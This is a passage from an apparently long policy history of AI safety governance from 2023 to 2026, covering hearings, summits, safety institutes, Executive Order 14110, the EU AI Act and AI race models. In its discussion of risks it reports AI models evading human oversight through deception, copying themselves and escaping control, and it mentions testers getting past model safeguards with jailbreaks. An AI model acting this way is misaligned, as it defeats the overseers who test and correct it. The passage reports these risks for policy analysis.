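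The senators said little about loss of control. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear, Altman replied only that the technology could "go quite wrong" in many ways. Senators asked more about elections, copyright and local news. They repeatedly brought up Congress's failure to regulate social media, which made them keen to act early on AI, but they focused on harms they already knew.

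Durbin, Graham and two other senators supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included a licensing body, but the 118th Congress did not enact it.

### The extinction statement and its critics

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to "open up discussion", as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported.

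This time the heads of the leading companies signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement called for no specific action, which helps explain why people who had refused to pause could sign it. In the Copenhagen School's terms, it named a threat and a referent object, humanity, but no exceptional measure.

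Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded the next day, saying people should be reassured that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. A week later, on a visit to Washington, he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety.

Some critics thought talk of extinction drew attention from harms that AI was already causing. Bruinsma and colleagues, describing this side of the debate, list lost jobs, disinformation and biased systems among the present risks. Legislators have limited time, and a company may be more comfortable discussing a future catastrophe than a present lawsuit. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models had already argued in March for attention to concrete present risks. The pause letter had cited their paper in its first footnote, and they objected in a statement published by Gebru's DAIR Institute.

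Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, replied that societies should deal with both. He said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI.

The limited evidence from 2023 supports Hendrycks on this point. Bruinsma and colleagues found that Swedish opinion articles put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, although 74 articles from one country are not enough to settle the question. Two weeks before the statement, American senators questioned Altman mostly about present harms. Biden's order later in the year had separate policies on workers, civil rights and privacy. Even so, officials might have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

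Other critics thought the warnings served the companies. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, wrote that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's terrifying power suited Altman's marketing strategy. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the center's funding was opaque and speculated that its campaign might be linked to the executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then took part when officials wrote the rules.

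This does little to explain who signed. Hinton had given up his job, many signatories were professors with nothing to sell, and the large companies disagreed, since Meta's leaders did not sign and IBM opposed an agency. Still, the objection does not depend on bad faith, because a licence costs a large company little and may stop a start-up altogether. Altman told senators that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source models, but this would protect them only if legislators set the threshold high enough. He was also less keen on actual rules than on regulation in general. In London on 24 May he told reporters that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, though he took this back two days later.

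### Sunak and the British taskforce

Altman was in London that day partly to see the prime minister. Sunak met him together with Hassabis and Amodei. According to their joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The meeting took place six days before the extinction statement, so Sunak was already taking the subject seriously when that statement came out.

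The three companies also agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. A foundation model is a general-purpose system such as the one behind ChatGPT. Ministers had announced the taskforce on 24 April, a month before the May meeting that is sometimes credited with creating it, and at first it had a rather different purpose. The UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said it would accelerate Britain's capability in the technology. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) described a plan to develop British models that could rival ChatGPT and build "sovereign" national capability.

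The plan included safety from the start. The April announcement, reprinted in insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), called the safety and reliability of such systems "the greatest capability we can develop". But it justified this on commercial grounds, saying that businesses and the public would adopt AI more confidently if they trusted it. NSCAI had made much the same argument in 2021 about soldiers' trust in AI.

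By June the priorities had changed. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce. He had called in an April *Financial Times* essay for a slower race towards "God-like AI". The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed safety research before the autumn summit as a key focus. Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and could make decisions quickly, as Britain's Vaccine Taskforce had done during the pandemic. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

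The companies promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety work, which was valuable because a government cannot judge a model without examining it. But the taskforce had no legal power to demand a model or delay a release. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, as they told the UK Parliament.

Kingdon's three streams describe this case well. ChatGPT and the scientists' warnings made AI risk a recognised problem, a prime minister wanted a subject on which Britain could lead, and he could redirect money already budgeted in April. Without that money, a safety body would probably have taken much longer to set up.

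### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

Britain also held the presidency of the UN Security Council that July and used it to call the Council's first meeting on AI. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired it on 18 July. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported a new UN body for AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. He also asked states to agree by 2026 on a legal ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

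Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued to the Council that governments could not leave AI development to companies alone and needed their own ability to test it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also addressing the Council, warned of a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. China's ambassador said he wanted to keep AI from becoming a runaway horse. Russia's representative doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI.

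The Council passed no resolution. Britain had set the agenda, so the meeting is mainly evidence of British priorities. In October Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts, which had no authority over states.

### Company promises and the Senate's further hearings

On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September.

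These promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, so the companies did not have to test what they were already selling. A company that broke them faced no specific penalty. When he opened another hearing four days later, Blumenthal praised the administration for seeing the need to act, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). The witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had all signed the extinction statement.

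Executives from Microsoft and Nvidia testified on 12 September. The Senate opened a separate series of AI Insight Forums the next day (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal's subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024.

In March 2026, Leach published a study of all six, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Leach sorted the 21 witnesses by the interest each represented and grouped passages of up to six lines from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Three assumptions came up frequently among both industry witnesses and senators.

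Senators heard that AI would bring tremendous benefits. Altman told them that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do so yet. In July, Blumenthal called both "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that caveat. Russell put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

Another view was that nobody could stop AI. William Dally of Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle. Blumenthal said of the pause that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

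The third assumption is that American companies advance American values and must stay ahead of foreign rivals. Leach calls this "AI nationalism", a term from a 2018 essay by Hogarth, who later chaired the British taskforce. Dally wanted controls that would preserve the American lead, and Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would strengthen the Chinese system.

The study is useful, but Leach claims too much. Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry and puts its share at ten of sixteen, but the study lists 21 witnesses. Of those, eight belong only to the technology industry and five more have present or past ties to it. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes and had little to do with AI safety. Leach also illustrates each assumption with quotations but does not count how often it appeared.

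Leach argues that these beliefs led to weak regulation. But in May, several senators who were sure AI was coming also wanted an agency to regulate it, and Graham's version could have put a company out of business. The belief that AI was inevitable seems to have turned senators against a pause more than against strict rules. Rivalry with China gave them another reason to reject a pause, since they expected Chinese developers to carry on.

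### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the British summit at Bletchley Park. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers many subjects besides safety, including immigration and fraud, and its strongest safety measure was a reporting requirement.

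The duty applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
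- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, for powerful cyber attacks
- "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The last example is loss of control, which the White House had largely set aside in 2016. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse, because users might get around them.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, how they protected the runs and the model weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a system do harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, was to write guidance on this testing. Until it did, companies had to report only the relevant tests they had already done, including any on biological weapons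 or on a model's ability to copy itself.

Officials needed a simple way to tell which models counted. Until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, the order used the amount of computation in training:

| What a company had to report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | more than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations in training |
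| Computing clusters in one data centre | capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with very fast internal connections |

A cluster just large enough to require reporting would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the general threshold at full speed. Actual training runs are slower and would likely take a month or more. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly a fifth of the threshold, and probably no model on the market was above it. The order therefore targeted the next generation of models and spared nearly every small developer, which partly answers the complaint that regulation would protect incumbents.

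A fixed threshold is easy for a company to apply, but it gradually misses more of the models that matter as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. The much lower threshold for biological data was meant to cover fairly small specialised models that might help someone design a pathogen.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The act lets the government demand information from companies, with a fine or up to a year in prison for wilful refusal, so the duty was binding, unlike the July promises. Using a law about defence supplies to collect reports on commercial software was still a stretch, and opponents soon complained about it. Invoking a defence law without a vote in Congress is roughly what the Copenhagen School means by an exceptional measure, but this one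 was mild, because the reporting duty did not let officials stop companies from training or releasing a model.

The order also linked AI safety to the rivalry with China. Despite the chip controls of 2022, a Chinese company could still rent computing power from an American cloud provider. Under a separate emergency power, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a very large model. The interim threshold was again 10^26 operations. The official aim was to prevent cyber attacks. Elsewhere the order said that the United States would promote AI safety with other countries, "including our competitors".

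Congress had not written any of this into law, so the next president could cancel it without Congress. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack.

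## Summits, safety institutes and first commitments, November 2023 to December 2024

Two days after Biden signed his order, ministers and officials from 28 countries, including the United States and China, met in Britain to discuss frontier AI. Over the next fourteen months, governments set up the first public bodies able to test frontier models, and 16 companies promised not to build systems whose risks they could not control. The European Union passed a law that placed duties on developers of the most powerful models, and the United States and China held their first official talks on AI risk.

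### The Bletchley summit

Sunak's government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government's introduction, *AI Safety Summit*, set a narrow scope centred on frontier AI. Organisers concentrated on misuse and loss of control and left bias, jobs and copyright to other international bodies.

In an open letter, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and researchers objected that the summit shut out the people AI already affected. Kamala Harris made a related point in London on the opening day, asking whether losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for the patient. The letter's complaint was fair, but few governments had a fixed position on frontier risks, which probably made agreement easier than it would have been on jobs or copyright.

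The decision to invite China caused more trouble at home. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Sunak replied that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. This is the shared-interest argument, that an agreement without one of the two main countries developing AI leaves much of the danger in place. As a compromise, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, took part on the first day, and Sunak limited the second day's talks on testing to a smaller group of friendly governments and companies.

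On the first day, all 28 countries and the EU endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of substantial risk. The American and Chinese governments both signed, although the White House had thought in 2016 that such concerns should have little impact on policy.

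The signatories promised very little, though. They agreed to cooperate "as appropriate" and to write their own policies, which might differ with "national circumstances". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) still called the declaration a "landmark agreement". The vague wording was probably necessary to get both the United States and China to sign.

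The summit also commissioned a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, as ministers told the UK Parliament. He released an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The report reviews the evidence without recommending policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can all support it. The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN.

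### The British and American safety institutes

At the time of the summit, Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first body of its kind. The institute, which was not a regulator, inherited the taskforce's initial £100 million. Ministers said they would keep its annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

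Harris announced an American AI safety institute on the summit's first day. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its director in February 2024, and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety in April. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, less than a tenth of the British taskforce's initial funding, although most of the leading AI companies were American.

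Neither institute could require companies to provide their models, so both relied on voluntary cooperation. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to allow testing of their systems before release. But by late April 2024, three of the four had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The British institute tested models with the access it could get. In May 2024 it published results for five unnamed models. Several answered difficult chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates. Some solved hacking exercises meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. All five gave harmful answers after basic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

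Access improved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the American institute examine major new models before and after release. The two institutes had agreed in April to work together, and that autumn they jointly tested two models before the public could use them:

| Model | Company's release | Institutes' published results |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
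| o1 (OpenAI) | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 |

The testers compared each model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development with those of earlier models. In the American hacking tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public challenges, while the best earlier model solved 35%. The testers also tried to get around Claude's safeguards and succeeded in most cases. They had limited time and warned that their findings were preliminary.

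These tests showed that a government team could examine an unreleased commercial model and give its developer useful results, but they gave the government no say in the release. Claude went on sale despite its weak safeguards, and outsiders saw the findings two to four weeks after the models were released.

Access also still depended on companies' goodwill, and politics could interrupt it. American officials later asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute and dropped the request in October 2026, according to Linford (2026), in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*. By then both governments had removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

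The institutes formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were the EU and nine countries, including Japan, Singapore and Kenya. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) noted that the American institute wanted the network to be "inclusive", but that China was not a member and had announced no plans for its own formal institute.

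### What the companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea held the second summit, largely online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the second, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) says these risks include models that could "evade human oversight". Chinese officials attended in person but signed neither text. China did sign again at the next summit, in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British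 AI policy.

The companies' promises were more specific than the governments'. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, France's Mistral, the Emirati firm G42 and China's Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Each company would do the following:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, during training
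- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so
- publish a safety framework that set all this out before the summit in France, in February 2025

The signatories also agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a company had crossed a threshold. On paper, the agreement went further than the White House promises of July 2023 because it included a promise to stop.

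Ten of the sixteen companies published a framework. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not, and IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. Of the four companies that joined later, Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic published frameworks, and China's MiniMax and 01.AI did not. In total, eight of the twenty signatories had no such framework, including all three Chinese companies, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found. Mistral and Zhipu still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

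Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments did not prompt those, but they probably prompted others. More than half of the twelve companies announced theirs in 2025, as the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted, and several did so just before the February deadline.

The frameworks are mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when such a company has crossed its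 own threshold, although the Seoul text requires that they be able to. For loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they had.

The low scores may be somewhat harsh, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices and the benchmark comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. A better comparison is with what AI companies already do. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

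The promise to stop has held up least well. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its framework's commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. The company kept its existing protections and promised regular public reports on risk.

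Williams and Freund came to accept most of this, partly because earlier versions already had an escape clause and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they said that a company that considers the problem collective should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic would still largely be assessing itself. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for a halt to such development, but anyone can check its finding by comparing the old and new frameworks.

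In the toy model from the first section, a company that stops alone gives up *V*, the value of a lead, but removes only its own share of the danger. A promise to stop alone was always likely to fail once a rival came close. The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach if they publicly explained why. Anthropic did explain, so it arguably followed the agreed procedure while giving up the most important promise.

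### The EU AI Act's rules for frontier models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI by use. Software that screened job applicants faced strict rules, while a spam filter faced almost none. This approach worked badly for a model like GPT-4, which can do both jobs and thousands of others. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added duties for the makers of such models. France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 for self-regulation instead, partly because they feared that binding rules would hurt European developers such as Mistral. Negotiators reached a deal in December, and national ministers gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened.

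The law requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and that failures could spread across the EU.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel, which partly makes up for the weakness of a fixed threshold.

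The European threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, low enough to include GPT-4. At full speed, the smallest cluster that companies had to report under that order could reach the European threshold in about 28 hours and the American one in about twelve days. The EU therefore covered models that people were already using, but its rules would also apply to more companies as computing got cheaper.

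A company with such a model has four further duties:

- to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce its systemic risks
- to record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office
- to protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack and theft

In the law's preamble, legislators described the risks they had in mind, including models that copy themselves. They also reused the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is the clearest case of the summit's language reaching a statute. A preamble creates no duties, but it guides courts and officials when they interpret the duties in the law.

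Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework. The Seoul promise has thus become part of a legal system for companies that sell in Europe. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral among the code's signatories. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but it must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does.

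The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first requests, to OpenAI and Anthropic, in October 2026, according to Linford (2026), in *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents*.

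### Safety between Washington and Beijing

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to start government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Chhabra's directorate had handled technology policy when the administration wrote the 2022 chip controls. Yang Tao, the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs, led the Chinese side.

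In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions and pressure. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. The chip controls had made it hard for Beijing to separate talks about risk from a policy of containment, especially with Chhabra in the American delegation.

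A lack of concern about the risks does not explain this. Wasil and Durgin collected public statements from leading scientists and officials in both countries, and found worries on each side about systems that deceive people, copy themselves or escape control. Chinese and American experts could describe the problem in similar terms even while their governments argued about chips. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common such views were.

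The United States and China cooperated more easily at the UN General Assembly, on two resolutions that excluded military AI. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

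Wasil and Durgin count the American resolution as a joint statement on safety, but the passage they quote defines safe AI by a long list of qualities, including "human-centric", "ethical" and "inclusive". Almost any government could support that list without accepting that people might lose control of AI. The resolutions are better evidence that the two powers were competing for developing countries' support and that neither wanted to vote against the other's text.

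Biden treated AI safety as a matter of national security in a memorandum of 24 October 2024, which his 2023 order had called for. He made the American safety institute the government's main contact with companies for testing, and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. Testers were to check whether the models could help people carry out cyber attacks or make biological and chemical weapons, and whether they might act maliciously on their own. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy would run classified tests on cyber and nuclear dangers.

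The same memorandum told agencies to adopt AI faster, attract foreign talent, protect American AI companies from spies and help them get power for data centres. It addressed long-term risk and rivalry with China in one presidential strategy, though the debates about them had been largely separate before 2022. The strategy treated safety largely as a means of competing, since officials argued, as NSCAI had, that agencies would use AI more readily if they trusted it. But the memorandum also gave security agencies the job of testing for loss of control, which NSCAI had hardly considered.

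A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. On 16 November, in Lima, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use such weapons. The White House and Beijing both included the affirmation in their accounts of the meeting. NSCAI had recommended seeking this commitment from China three years earlier.

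The statement required little of either side, because neither is known to have planned to let a machine make that decision. The leaders did not agree on any way to verify compliance. The statement also did not cover AI that advises commanders or analyses warning data, where a mistake could lead a person to order a launch. Still, it was the first time the two presidents had jointly accepted a limit on what AI should do, and it came six months after talks in Geneva had produced nothing.

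### Which measures were binding

Only the EU's rules fully meet the first section's standard for a binding rule, and companies did not have to follow them until August 2025.

| Measure | Who had a legal duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul declarations | Nobody | None |
| Seoul company commitments | Nobody | None |
| EU AI Act, frontier rules | Companies offering models in the EU | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
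| General Assembly resolutions | Nobody | None |
| US memorandum | Federal agencies | Discipline within government |
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement | Nobody | None |

The American memorandum bound officials but left companies free to refuse a test, and a later president could replace it. Congress passed no law on frontier models in this period. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models. The EU's law also leaves a large gap by exempting AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

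## Arguments that made superintelligence a question of strategy, 2024–2025

Four texts published between June 2024 and April 2025 brought superintelligence into the argument over American strategy towards China. Their writers expected it within years rather than decades, and most of them thought the first state to build it might dominate all others. They disagreed about whether to race to build it, to threaten anyone who raced, or to slow down. A short mathematical model from 2013 had already captured much of that disagreement.

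### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. It then picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as planned with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

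The spread of capability, μ, matters because a small cut in safety rarely changes the winner when teams differ widely in skill. Enmity, *e*, also matters. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × *s* × *e*/μ on average. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has added risk for nothing, at an average cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

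*s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*n* × *e*), with a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which makes it 80%. The paper also has formulas for teams that know more, and with μ = 1 they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
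|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every case. Knowledge of capabilities makes it more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity *e*, again up to 1. The leader can therefore take more care if it is further ahead or if losing matters less to it.

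Armstrong and colleagues listed some of their model's simplifications. All teams are equally hostile to one another, and they reach equilibrium immediately instead of reacting to each other over time. The model has no government that could set a minimum level of safety, and teams cannot bargain with or attack their rivals. Safety work always slows a team down, although in practice some of it also improves the product. The percentages are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. Still, most later arguments about racing concern either the size of the lead or the degree of enmity.

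### Aschenbrenner and the call for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired that April, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays built on two trends. The computation used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were making that computation about three times as effective each year. Together they produced a roughly tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and called it "strikingly plausible" that this would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, by 2027. He argued that many copies of such a system could then do AI research themselves and fit a decade of progress into a year or less. Bostrom had made the same basic argument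 in 2014 without giving a date.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States had to stay ahead of China and that AI laboratories had to guard their secrets far better. He expected the government to take over their work by 2027 or 2028. He also argued on safety grounds that a two-month lead would leave the United States no time for precautions, while a two-year lead would let it slow down at the most dangerous point. In terms of the model, he took enmity as given and wanted a bigger lead.

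Such a lead may be hard to keep, judging by the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In a 2022 study that Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies had penetrated the project. He thought key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory. Rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have little time for safety work, so Ord rejected plans that left it until the end.

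A Manhattan Project for AGI soon became official advice. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress had set up in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, made it the first recommendation of its annual report. The commission advised Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). It wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. The recommendation did not cover testing or how to keep such a system under control.

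Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out what a call to race has to assume:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
- A nation's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Somebody else is racing or soon will be.

If all four hold, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma, as in the toy model from the first section. In the paper's example, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

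Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that these payoffs leave out the dangers of racing to the state that races, including a higher risk of a preventive war or of losing control of the AI. If these dangers lower a state's payoff from racing by more than 2 points, it should not race at all. If they lower it by between 1 and 2, the state should race only when its rival does, so the choice depends on the fourth assumption. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American programme of the kind the commission proposed could help start a race.

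### *Superintelligence Strategy* and *AI 2027*

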